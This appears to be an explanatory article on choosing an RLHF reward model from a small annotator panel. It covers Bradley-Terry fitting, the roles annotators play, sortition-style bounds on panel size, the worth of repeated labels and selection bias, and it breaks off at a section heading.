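# Choosing a reward model from a small annotator panel when most users are unobserved

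## A few annotators, one reward model and many unseen users

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant method of fitting language models, the systems behind chatbots, to human preferences. A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of documents. The developer then shows people several answers to the same prompt and asks which is best. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any answer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

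The people who make the choices are called annotators or labelers. A developer usually has a few dozen to a few thousand of them, while the finished system may have millions of users whose preferences the developer never learns. The annotators also disagree, so the developer has to combine conflicting reports from a small panel into one score that will shape the system for everybody. This problem involves both statistics, because the panel is a sample of some larger group, and social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

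### From comparisons to a reward model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-known early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a contractor who ranks nine answers supplies 36.

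To get from comparisons to scores, the developer needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If answer x has reward r(x) and answer y has reward r(y), a person prefers x with probability

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, often written σ, applied to the difference in reward. Two answers with equal rewards are each chosen half the time. If the reward for x is 1 point higher, x has a 73% chance of being chosen, and if it is 2 points higher, the chance is 88%.

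The developer observes the annotators' choices and has to infer the rewards from them. Maximum likelihood fitting finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, by maximising the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. If there are only two answers and x wins 75 comparisons out of 100, the fitted gap between their rewards is ln(75/25), or about 1.1. The probabilities depend only on these gaps, so adding 10 points to every reward doesn't change them. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point so that the contractors' demonstration answers had an average score of 0. Since no one can compare every possible answer, the reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its scores fit the comparisons, and the network can then score answers that no annotator has seen.

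In the last step the developer trains the language model to maximise

average reward − λ × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the old model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the language model can drift towards odd answers that happen to score well but are far from anything the annotators compared. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyses a setting in which the two methods lead to the same result, so most of what holds for one holds for the other.

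The Bradley-Terry formula describes one person's choices, but developers commonly use it to fit one reward model to everybody's comparisons. Gölz and colleagues say that the resulting model belongs to a "mythical user". If 100 people compare x and y and the split is 75 to 25, the fitted reward gap is 1.1 whether all of them lean mildly towards x or 75 are sure of x and 25 are sure of y.

### How many people stand behind the scores

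Both the total number of annotators and the number who judge each pair of answers matter here. InstructGPT had about 40 contractors, and most comparisons had a single labeler because of cost. Public datasets have since grown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest open multilingual one, Community Alignment, which was collected at Meta from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The paper compares it with two earlier datasets, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) and PRISM, whose makers sought a demographically balanced panel. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes another dataset, MultiPref, which has two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers on every comparison.

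| Data | Annotators in all | Size | Annotators on the same item |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 40 | rankings for 33,000 prompts | one for most comparisons |
| Anthropic HH | 115 | 169,352 comparisons | one |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 comparisons | one |
| MultiPref | 227 | 10,461 comparisons | four |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | at least ten on 2,582 prompts |

The totals somewhat overstate how many people a developer hears from. PRISM had 1,500 participants, but only one of them gave feedback on any particular prompt. The number of comparisons per annotator also varies widely across datasets. HH averages nearly 1,500, while the median annotator supplied 19 in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment.

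Some datasets have larger panels per item, but not always to capture differences of opinion. *HPSv3* (2025), on preferences between computer-generated images, reports 9 to 19 annotators for each pair. However, its training set kept only pairs on which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%, which excluded the pairs that divided people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), whose method depends on measuring disagreement, needed at least two judgments per response, and one of its four datasets had a single labeler for most comparisons.

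Outsiders know less about commercial systems. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reviewed Google's reports on its 2023 and 2024 Gemini models and found neither the volume of preference data nor any specific account of how the company trained or screened its labelers.

### What the annotators are for

Whether 40 contractors are too few depends on what the developer wants from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to settle, so a designer who disagrees with a label has no reason to keep it. Under *evidence*, the labels give the designers independent grounds for beliefs about a factual question (is this dosage correct?) or about the community (do people here find this joke offensive?). Under *authority*, annotators decide as representatives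 of the public, and their labels give the developer a reason to act because of who the annotators are, even where no correct answer exists.

Each role calls for different people and a different way of combining their labels:

| Role of the annotators | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | people likely to judge as the designers would | against the designers' own labels, or against each other | a single yes or no, with disagreement as noise |
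| Evidence about facts | people with relevant expertise | against each other | a single yes or no usually suffices |
| Evidence about the community's views | a representative pool, or people who know those views well | neither check fits | keep the share on each side |
| Authority | a random, representative group | neither check fits | a moral question, with majority rule as a starting point |

The unseen population is the target in two of these cases, when annotators give evidence about what the community thinks and when they hold authority on its behalf. If the panel is only evidence, a developer with a better source, such as a large survey of actual users, may set its verdict aside. If the panel has authority, the developer has to obey it within reason. Coyne thinks this authority comes from random or representative selection together with the developer's consent to be bound. He finds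 it implausible that a lone annotator has any such authority, while a randomly chosen group, a "mini-legislature", has a better claim.

By this test, InstructGPT did not aim at its users. Coyne classes it as extension, and there is strong support for that reading. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelers' instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff for applicants. Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the labelers'. Screening for agreement is sensible when the aim is to copy the designers, but it makes it harder to learn about the public because it removes people whose disagreement would have been informative. Anthropic's researchers did not filter their crowdworkers by agreement and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw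 fit. Coyne classes this approach as evidence.

Coyne would put only some questions to the population. He would leave a chatbot's tone largely to its designers, who have a kind of property right in it, and would consult people with the relevant knowledge on factual accuracy. He would reserve authority for matters like political controversy. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no outside standard settles the question, he thinks extension and authority can both be appropriate. The developer therefore has to decide whether to take the welfare of unseen users as the goal, because the labels can't determine that.

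### The problem stated exactly

Suppose the developer has made that decision and must settle on a reward model r. Every user has a utility u(r), a number between 0 and 1 for how well the system that results from r serves that person. A probability distribution D over these utilities describes the population: it gives the chance that a randomly chosen user has any particular pattern of likes and dislikes. The developer doesn't know D. Population welfare is the average

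W(r) = E[u(r)], with u drawn at random from D.

The developer recruits a panel of k annotators. Each annotator supplies n labels, and each label is a choice between two answers. An aggregation rule takes all k × n labels and returns one reward model, or a lottery over several. A good rule brings W as close as possible to the highest value any available reward model could reach.

This follows Gölz and colleagues closely, although they consider one prompt at a time, and their options are answers to it. They give each person a separate Bradley-Terry model, in which the person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A higher β means that choices follow utility more reliably. At β = 5, someone who gets 0.2 more utility from x than from y picks x 73% of the time. They measure a method by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility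 the method achieves.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set a slightly different goal, the average utility of the k annotators themselves. This is reasonable if the annotators represent the population, as they explicitly assume. If the assumption fails, a rule that is perfect for the panel can still serve users poorly. Averaging also allows small gains for many people to outweigh a serious loss for a few. MaxMin-RLHF instead maximises the utility of the worst-off annotator or group.

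The available reward models may be m finished models, from which the developer picks one, for example by counting how often each agrees with the panel's labels. Or the developer may fit the parameters of a new model. In the simplest version, which Kleine Buening and colleagues use, an answer has d measurable features and a person's reward is a weighted sum of them, so fitting a reward model means choosing d weights. Picking from a list is like an election, so voting theory is relevant. Fitting weights allows operations that make no sense for candidates in an election, such as averaging two people's weights or taking the median of several people's.

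Fitting a reward model also leaves more room for error than choosing among three finished ones, because a flexible model has far more scope to match the quirks of the few people on the panel. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats the population as a distribution and the labels as a finite sample from it. It shows that, for yes-or-no questions, the sample must grow with the flexibility of the set from which the developer chooses.

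### Five annotators and a scale of caution

In a simple example, a developer wants to set how cautious an assistant should be with medical questions, from 0 (it answers everything without a warning) to 10 (it refers every question to a doctor). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people may prefer a cautious answer in safety-critical domains and dislike it in casual conversation, with no single correct preference. The panel has five annotators, whose ideal levels are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10. We can treat each whole number on the scale as a finished reward model, which gives eleven to choose from, or treat the level as a single parameter to fit.

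The annotators' preferences are *single-peaked* if each person has one ideal level and likes the alternatives less the further they lie from it on either side. The annotator with ideal 4 prefers 5 to 7, and 3 to 1. Single-peakedness alone doesn't determine whether this person prefers 3 or 6, because these lie on opposite sides of the peak. The condition would fail for someone who wants either a frank answer or a plain referral to a doctor, and finds a partial answer full of warnings worse than both. This person's preferences have two peaks, at 0 and 10.

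Suppose the developer asks annotators for their ideal levels and takes the average. Honest reports give (2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 10)/5 = 5. The annotator whose ideal is 6 would like slightly more caution and can get it by reporting 10, which raises the average to 5.8. A rule is *strategyproof* if no annotator can get an outcome they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report, so averaging is not strategyproof. Taking the middle report instead gives 4, and the result stays at 4 if the same annotator reports 10. This rule is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked.

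Kleine Buening and colleagues model a lie in pairwise labels as an annotator labeling every pair as though they had some other reward function. They call a method strategyproof if lying this way never raises the annotator's expected utility.

### Where welfare is lost

Five things can make the chosen reward model worse for the population than the best one: chance in who joins the panel, a panel unlike the users, labels that don't record how strong preferences are, annotators who misreport their preferences, and the aggregation rule itself.

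Chance affects the result even when recruitment is fair. If the draw had included a second person with ideal 3 instead of the person with ideal 10, the average would have been 3.6 rather than 5 and the middle report 3 rather than 4, even though the users were the same. Generalisation error is Qiu's term for the gap between how well a choice does on the sample and how well it does in the population. This gap shrinks as the sample grows.

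If one country's labeling firms supply all the annotators, even a panel of five thousand will give a precise estimate only of the preferences of people who work for those firms. InstructGPT's labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. To test whether their results carried over to other people, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and predicted the choices of the group left out. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for labelers whose data went into the training. The small drop is encouraging, but the people left out were contractors on the same project, so their choices are weak evidence about the preferences of a nurse in Brazil or a teenager in India.

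A label records which option a person chose but not how strongly they prefer it, and average utility depends on that strength. Suppose the annotator with ideal 10 has a dangerous drug allergy, while the other four hardly notice a step or two on the scale. If each of the five gives one label comparing level 4 with level 6, nothing in the allergic annotator's label shows that the choice matters more to them. The Bradley-Terry assumption helps a little, because it implies that people with strong preferences choose more consistently, so many repeated comparisons from one person would reveal how strong their preferences are. But Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person supplies only one comparison, no method can avoid some loss, however many people take part.

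Labels also give no information about answers the annotators never saw. If all the candidate answers fall between 3 and 5 on the scale, the annotator with ideal 10 can only pick the least bad. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in real data when they surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. In 60 to 80% of cases, four answers sampled from a model in the usual way included none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards what the World Values Survey calls survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security). Many of the people surveyed preferred answers of these kinds.

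The harm misreports cause depends on the rule the developer uses. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that under one existing method, a single strategic annotator out of k can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad. This is a theoretical worst case and doesn't show how often paid annotators misreport strategically.

The last loss remains even if a representative panel reports honestly and in full. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains that different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes. For the five annotators, averaging their ideals gives 5, taking the middle report gives 4, and minimizing the distance to the furthest annotator's ideal gives 6, halfway between 2 and 10. Which level has the highest welfare depends on how quickly people's utility falls as the system moves away from their ideals, and the five ideal points don't show that. If preferences are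 single-peaked on a line, there is a level that no majority would swap for another. Without single-peakedness, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so a majority would prefer something else whichever option is chosen.

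## How large a randomly drawn panel must be

If every annotator reports truthfully and the developer draws the panel uniformly at random from all users, the main source of error is chance in who joins the panel. A uniform draw is an idealisation even for citizens' assemblies, whose organisers work hard at random selection, because many of the people they invite decline, as *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) points out. The ideal case still shows how many annotators a developer needs to keep the error from chance small.

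### The median of a small panel

Suppose the developer adopts the panel's median ideal level on the same 0 to 10 scale of caution. A modest requirement is that this level fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the population's ideal levels, so that at least 40% of users lie on each side of it.

The panel's median falls below the 40th percentile exactly when more than half of the annotators do. Each annotator has a 40% chance of being that far down, so the number who are follows a binomial distribution. The same reasoning applies above the 60th percentile, and both can't happen at once. For an odd panel size k, the chance of a miss is therefore

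P(miss) = 2 × Σ C(k, j) × 0.4^j × 0.6^(k−j), with j running from (k + 1)/2 to k,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of k. With k = 5 the sum has three terms, 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317, and doubling it gives 0.63. So a panel of five misses this fairly wide target more often than it hits it. The chance of a miss is 0.49 with 11 annotators, 0.19 with 41 (about the size of InstructGPT's panel) and 0.04 with 101.

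The required panel size doesn't depend on the number of users as long as the population is much larger than the panel, so 101 annotators work equally well for ten thousand users and for a billion. In a large panel of k annotators, the population percentile of the panel's median has a standard deviation of about 50/√k points, which is 5 points for k = 101. Halving this error takes four times as many annotators, so a developer who wants the median between the 45th and 55th percentiles, again with a 4% chance of a miss, needs about 400.

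The developer can also use the reports to estimate how uncertain the median is. The population's median lies outside the range of five reports only if all five fall on the same side of it, which has probability 2 × 0.5^5, or about 6%. For the panel with ideals 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10, the developer can be 94% confident that the population's median is between 2 and 10, which rules out very little. With 101 annotators, the developer can be about 95% confident that it is between the 41st and 61st lowest reports.

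A panel can miss by many percentiles without making users much worse off. Suppose 55% of users want level 0, 45% want level 10, and each user's loss is the distance between the system's level and their ideal. Level 0 is best, with an average loss of 4.5. A panel of five has a 41% chance of choosing level 10 instead, but this raises the average loss only to 5.5. To judge a panel by its effect on welfare, we need to know both how often it errs and how much each error raises the average loss.

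### A bound that holds for any random panel

*Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) combines the two in a measure called metric distortion. It places users and options in a metric space, where any two points have a distance between them and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). The farther an option is from a user, the less it suits them. The panel chooses the option with the smallest total distance to its own members. Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the expected total distance from the population to that choice and the lowest total distance that any option could achieve. A value of 1 is perfect. Gölz and colleagues compare utilities instead of distances, so their figures can't be compared directly with these.

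Consider first a developer who picks the panel by a fixed procedure with no element of chance, perhaps with full knowledge of where every user sits. If there are N users and k annotators, the distortion can come arbitrarily close to

5 − 12k/(N + 2k).

The proof uses only two options, A and B, and any two users are 2 apart. Option A is slightly less than 3 from each panel member and slightly less than 5 from everyone else, while option B is 3 from each panel member and 1 from everyone else. Each panel member is slightly closer to A, so the panel prefers A. With N users, k of them on the panel, the distances to A total about 5(N − k) + 3k, and the distances to B total (N − k) + 3k. With 40 annotators and a million users, the total for A is about 4.9995 times the total for B.

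Random selection does better. Caragiannis and colleagues call a selection method fair if every user has the same chance, k/N, of joining the panel, and they prove that any fair method has a distortion of at most 3 − 2k/N. In the short proof, c is the panel's choice, c* is the best option for the population, and A is the panel members' average distance to c*.

Because the panel chose c, its members are on average at least as close to c as to c*. Their total cost is therefore no higher than it would be under c*. For a user i outside the panel, the triangle inequality gives

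d(i, c) ≤ d(i, c*) + d(c*, c),

so each of the N − k outsiders loses at most d(c*, c) from the panel's mistake. That distance can't be large, because every panel member i also satisfies d(c*, c) ≤ d(i, c*) + d(i, c). Averaging this over the panel gives d(c*, c) ≤ 2A, since the members' average distance to c is at most A. Adding insiders and outsiders together,

cost(c) ≤ cost(c*) + 2(N − k) × A.

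Randomness comes in only at the last step. Since everyone has the same chance of selection, the expected value of A is the average distance to c* in the whole population, cost(c*)/N. Substituting this gives

expected cost(c) ≤ cost(c*) × (1 + 2(N − k)/N) = (3 − 2k/N) × cost(c*).

This guarantee covers even a single annotator picked at random, but it barely improves as the panel grows. With a million users, 40 annotators bring the bound down from 3 to 2.99992. The bound cannot be lowered in general, because Caragiannis and colleagues construct a case that reaches it. In their case, one option is about 3 from every user, and every possible panel also has an option that lies 3 from its members and 9 from everyone else. Whichever panel the developer draws, its members choose the option tailored to them, which is about three times as far from the rest of the population as the first option. The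 choice overfits to the panel because the set of options is rich enough to include one that suits any small group.

Dividing annotators into many small groups doesn't remove the problem. Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025), in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, consider groups of constant size that each choose the option closest to their members. Even if every possible group reports its choice, no rule for combining those choices guarantees a distortion below 3.

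### When the number of options is limited

The bad example needs an enormous number of options. Caragiannis and colleagues show that with m options, a uniformly drawn panel with on the order of ln(m/ε)/ε² members brings the expected cost within a factor 1 + ε of the lowest possible.

The logarithm comes from bounding the probability that the panel picks any worse option over the best one, c*. Each panel member favours either c* or a given worse option a by at most the distance between the two options, and the population as a whole favours c*. The panel picks a only if its members' combined preferences favour a. The probability of this falls exponentially in k, at a rate proportional to ε² when a's average distance from the population is at least 1 + ε/2 times that of c*. There are at most m − 1 worse options, so the probability that any of them wins by chance is at most m − 1 times the bound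 for one, and increasing k in proportion to ln m is enough to offset that factor. Options that are far worse need a separate argument, but the conclusion is the same.

The constants in the proof are large. It requires roughly

k ≥ (12.5/ε²) × ln(144m/ε).

For the eleven caution levels, this is about 400 annotators at ε = 0.5 and 12,100 at ε = 0.1. Going from eleven options to a million raises the second figure only to about 26,400, so panel size depends much more on the accuracy required than on the number of options.

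These numbers are sufficient, but a real panel may need far fewer people. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that for about ten million options or more, and ε of at most 1/30, there are populations for which no panel of up to ln(m − 1)/(288ε²) people is large enough. With ten million options and ε = 1/30, a guarantee that holds for every population therefore requires more than 50 annotators, and about 276,000 are enough. The true requirement could be anywhere between these figures, so the result is more useful for judging how panel size should scale than for setting a recruitment target.

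Some evidence suggests that the worst cases are unusual. Caragiannis and colleagues drew random panels of 1 to 40 people from two surveys, one of 32,561 Americans and one of 2,498 Austrians, and treated every respondent as an option. Average distortion fell quickly towards 1 as the panels grew, and it fell faster in the Austrian data, which had fewer options. However, they computed the distances between people from randomly weighted characteristics such as sex and education, not from their opinions, and preferences about a chatbot may cluster differently.

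The logarithmic result also depends on drawing annotators separately. Suppose half of the users hold one view and half another, and a coin flip decides which half supplies the whole panel. Every user has the same chance of selection, so the bound of 3 applies, but the distortion can come arbitrarily close to 2 even with only two options and a panel containing half the population. A developer who hires the whole panel from one randomly chosen labeling firm runs the same kind of risk if each firm's workers think alike.

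### Unlucky panels

Distortion is an average over all the panels the developer might have drawn, but users are affected only by the panel actually drawn. Suppose 40 users out of a million are at option A and everyone else is at option B, one unit away. A uniform draw of 40 people could, in principle, select all 40 users at A. That panel would choose A, and the total distance from users to the chosen option would be 999,960. Choosing B would give the minimum of 40, so the panel's choice is 24,999 times worse.

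The chance of that draw is negligible, but less extreme unrepresentative draws are common in small panels. If 30% of users want A and 70% want B, a panel of five has a 16% chance of a majority for A, while a panel of 101 has a chance below 1 in 50,000. Choosing A would go against the preference of 2.3 times as many users as choosing B.

Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, give a general version of this calculation. Let M be the average distance between users and the best option. They show that the panel's choice lies within T × M of the best option, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

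k = 2 × ln(1/δ) / ln(T²/(4(T − 1))).

This works for any T above 2 and in any metric space, even with infinitely many options. For a 95% guarantee (δ = 0.05), it gives:

| Distance from the best option, at most | Annotators needed | Average cost to users, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × M | 6 | 11 × M |
| 4 × M | 21 | 5 × M |
| 3 × M | 51 | 4 × M |
| 2.5 × M | 147 | 3.5 × M |

The last column follows from the triangle inequality: moving the system by T × M can add no more than that to anyone's cost.

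The proof of the bound of 3 shows why the threshold is at 2. A panel can choose an option at distance D from the best one only if its members lie, on average, at least D/2 from the best one. For D = 4M, the members must be on average twice as far out as the typical user, which takes an unusual draw. (Brustle and colleagues cap each person's distance first, so that one remote individual can't produce such an average alone.) For D = 2M, a typical panel could choose an option that far away. Brustle and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails there, because for every panel size, some population gives at least a one-in-four chance of an error of 2M or more.

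So a few dozen random annotators make a very large error unlikely, but moderate errors remain possible. Ruling out disastrous panels altogether requires more careful selection. Caragiannis and colleagues study an algorithm called Fair Greedy Capture, which expands a ball around every user at the same speed until one ball contains N/k people. The algorithm draws one of them at random for the panel, sets the others aside, and repeats the process on the remaining users. For k of at least 3, every panel it can produce keeps the cost within 127 times the minimum, regardless of population size. That is a weak guarantee, although the algorithm also did better than uniform selection in their experiments. A larger obstacle is that the developer must know every user's position before running the algorithm, and the panel is supposed to reveal those positions.

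### Fitting parameters instead of choosing from a list

A bound that grows with ln m is no use when the developer fits a parameter that can take any value, because m is then infinite. Brustle and colleagues replace the number of options with the dimension t of the space. In that case, a uniform panel of order

(t/ε²) × ln(1/ε)

achieves an expected cost within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum. The argument first uses the outlier result to show that the panel's choice almost certainly lies in a ball around the best option. It then covers that ball with small balls, about (1/ε)^t of them, and treats each centre as an option on a finite list. The logarithm of (1/ε)^t is t × ln(1/ε), which is where the dimension comes from.

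There is also a proof that, for one standard way of measuring distance in t dimensions, every procedure needs at least order t/ε² people, so the required panel size does grow with dimension. If users' costs depend on the distance between the fitted weights and their own ideal weights, a reward model with ten weights can require about ten times as many annotators as a single scale of caution. The bound is probably too pessimistic if applied literally to a neural network with billions of parameters, where it could require more annotators than there are people. Many different parameter settings produce nearly the same scores, and what users care about may vary along far fewer dimensions than the network has weights.

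The results so far assume that the panel finds the best option for its own members. Brustle and colleagues relax this assumption for a different problem, dividing a budget among m projects when each person's cost changes smoothly with the division. With a panel of order (m/ε²) × ln(1/ε) people, if the panel's decision costs its members at most ρ times their minimum, the expected cost to the population is at most ρ times its own minimum plus ε. This is useful for strategyproof rules, which often give up some welfare to remove the incentive to lie. If a rule's loss is bounded for a large random panel, the same bound holds in expectation for the population, up to ε.

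### Many yes-or-no questions

Preference labels resemble a long series of two-way choices, for which much smaller panels suffice. *Representative Committees of Peers* (Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2020) studies a random committee of k people that decides each of many binary issues by majority vote. Each person's loss is the number of issues decided against them. The expected total loss is within a factor 1 + O(1/√k) of the total under a vote of the whole population, for any number of issues and any pattern of preferences.

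A single issue is enough to see why. Let a share p of the population, less than half, be in the minority, and let q be the probability that the committee's majority sides with them. If it does, the losing share is 1 − p instead of p, so the cost ratio is

((1 − q)p + q(1 − p))/p = 1 + q(1 − 2p)/p.

With one committee member, q = p and the ratio is 2 − 2p, which approaches 2 as the minority shrinks. With three members, q = 3p² − 2p³, and the ratio peaks at 1.316, the figure Meir and colleagues report, when the minority is about 23% of the population. Adding issues can't raise the worst-case ratio, because the ratio for the total is at most the largest ratio on any single issue.

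The same formula gives the worst case for larger panels, shown here beside the chance of a badly placed median:

| Panel size | Chance that the median misses the 40th–60th percentile range | Worst-case cost ratio on yes-or-no issues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.22 |
| 11 | 0.49 | 1.13 |
| 41 | 0.19 | 1.06 |
| 101 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

A panel of 41 loses at most about 6%. It most often gets an issue wrong when the population is almost evenly split, and then the wrong decision disappoints only slightly more people than the right one. But the model counts every disagreement equally, including the allergic annotator's, so a 6% loss by this measure may be much more than 6% of the harm.

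Meir and colleagues also ask how large a committee should be if each member costs a fixed amount. With k members, the loss summed over all N users shrinks like N/√k, while the cost of recruitment grows like k, so the best k is of order N^(2/3). For a million users, that is 10,000 times a factor that depends on what an annotator costs and how much users lose from a bad decision. By this standard, a developer with more users should hire more annotators, even though the accuracy of a given panel doesn't depend on the number of users.

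### Counting labels instead of people

All the bounds above are in terms of the number of people, and they assume that each panel member's preferences are fully known. A developer has labels, usually far more of them than people, and may hope that the number of labels is what matters.

Qiu proves a guarantee in terms of labels. It covers issues with two outcomes, which avoids the impossibility theorems he proves for three or more. The score of a candidate reward model is the share of person-issue pairs on which it agrees with the person. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's score in the sample is within ε of its score in the population if the number of labels is at least

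(c/ε²) × V × (ln V + ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)),

where c is a constant that Qiu leaves unspecified. V is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of candidates is. It is the largest number of issues on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of answers.

On the caution scale, V is only 1. A candidate ranks two levels according to whether its own level lies above or below their midpoint. No candidate can lie below the lower of two midpoints and above the higher one, so two comparisons can't produce all four combinations of rankings. For a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, V is at most d.

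The guarantee has to hold for every candidate at once because the developer picks the winner after seeing the labels. A candidate that happens to suit the sample is more likely to win, so the winner's sample score tends to be too high. If no score is off by more than ε, the winner is overrated by at most ε and the best candidate is underrated by at most ε, so the winner's true score is at most 2ε below the best candidate's. Qiu shows this for majority vote, which selects the candidate that agrees with the most labels.

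The formula is hard to apply to real datasets because they take many labels from the same person. Qiu's sample consists of independent pairs, each made by drawing a new issue and then a new preference on it from the population. If a single annotator supplied a million labels, the formula would imply that the developer knew the population's preferences almost perfectly, even though all the labels reflected one person's preferences.

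A safer calculation treats each person as one observation. Suppose the developer chooses among m finished reward models and gives each annotator a separately drawn set of prompts. An annotator's rate of agreement with a given model is a number between 0 and 1, and these rates are independent across annotators, however closely one person's labels resemble each other. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of such numbers strays from its expected value, then gives

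P(some model's score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2m × exp(−2kε²).

With eleven models and 95% confidence, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires 305 annotators. With 40 annotators, the bound on the error is 0.28, which is too large to distinguish most candidates. If each of the 40 supplied 1,000 labels and the developer wrongly treated all 40,000 labels as independent, the same inequality would give a bound below 0.01.

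### What 40,000 labels from 40 people are worth

Most cases fall between these extremes, because a second label from the same annotator adds some information. How much it adds depends on how much annotators differ from each other and how much each annotator's answers vary between items.

Suppose the developer wants to estimate an average μ, such as how often users prefer the more cautious of two answers. Write label j from annotator i as

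y_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij.

Here a_i is the annotator's lasting departure from the average, with variance s_b² between people, and e_ij is the variation from item to item, with variance s_w² within a person. All these terms are independent. The mean of one annotator's n labels has variance s_b² + s_w²/n, because extra labels average out the e terms but leave a_i untouched. Averaging over k annotators divides this by k, so the standard error is

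SE = √(s_b²/k + s_w²/(kn)).

More labels per person shrink only the second term. The first one falls only when the developer recruits more people.

Let r = s_b²/(s_b² + s_w²) be the share of the total variance s² = s_b² + s_w² that lies between people. Substituting s_b² = r × s² and s_w² = (1 − r) × s² into the squared standard error gives

SE² = (s²/(kn)) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The first factor is what kn independent labels would give. The second, which survey statisticians call the design effect, is the proportional increase due to clustering. Dividing kn by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative.

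Suppose 40 annotators give 1,000 labels each, with r = 0.05 for illustration. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, so the 40,000 labels give as much information as 40,000/50.95, or about 785, independent ones. If users prefer the cautious answer half the time, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for 40,000 independent labels. In this example, an r of 0.05 means that individual annotators' rates of choosing the cautious answer have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points around 50%, so the public is not sharply divided.

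Most of those labels add almost nothing:

| Labels from each of 40 annotators | Total labels | Equivalent independent labels (r = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 800 | 410 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 672 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 785 |
| no limit | no limit | 800 |

The ceiling is k/r, here 40/0.05. Spreading the same 40,000 labels over 4,000 annotators with ten each would make them worth about 27,600.

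By this formula, a dataset with fewer comparisons can have the larger effective sample size. If r were 0.05 in both HH and PRISM and each annotator had contributed equally, HH's 169,352 comparisons from 115 people would be equivalent to about 2,300 independent ones, and PRISM's 27,172 from 1,500 people to about 14,600. Unequal workloads would lower both figures.

The value of r depends on the question. For the panel of 40, the labels are worth about 3,600 independent ones if r = 0.01 and only about 200 if r = 0.2. Annotators should differ little on whether an answer contains an arithmetic error, so r should be small and long labeling sessions should reduce accuracy only slightly. People hold stable and different views on political controversies and the right level of caution, so r is likely to be larger for these questions, and the number of people matters most. Comparisons taken from a ranking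 are also not independent, because the 36 comparisons in one contractor's ranking of nine answers all reuse the same nine judgments. The model above treats them as separate draws and so overstates what they are worth.

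## When the annotators are not a random sample of the users

Recruiting more people reduces the error from chance, but it doesn't help if annotators want different things from other users. Suppose half of users have an ideal caution level of 2 and half have an ideal of 8, so the average is 5. If users who want little caution are twice as likely to become annotators, they will make up about two thirds of a large panel, and the panel's average will be close to 4. The standard error is about 0.28 with a hundred annotators and about 0.03 with ten thousand, but both panels are estimating 4 when the average for all users is 5.

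This error has a simple formula. Let π be a user's chance of joining the panel and u the quantity the developer wants to average. As the panel grows, its average approaches

E[πu]/E[π] = E[u] + Cov(π, u)/E[π].

The last term is the selection bias. In the example, if the two chances of joining are in the ratio 2 to 1, the bias is −1.5/1.5 = −1. The bias is zero whenever joining is unrelated to what people want, so a panel can look quite unlike the users and still give the right answer. A panel of left-handed people, for example, would probably give the right answer. But many of the factors that affect who becomes an annotator, such as language, education and occupation, plausibly also affect what people want from a chatbot.

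### How annotators come to differ from users

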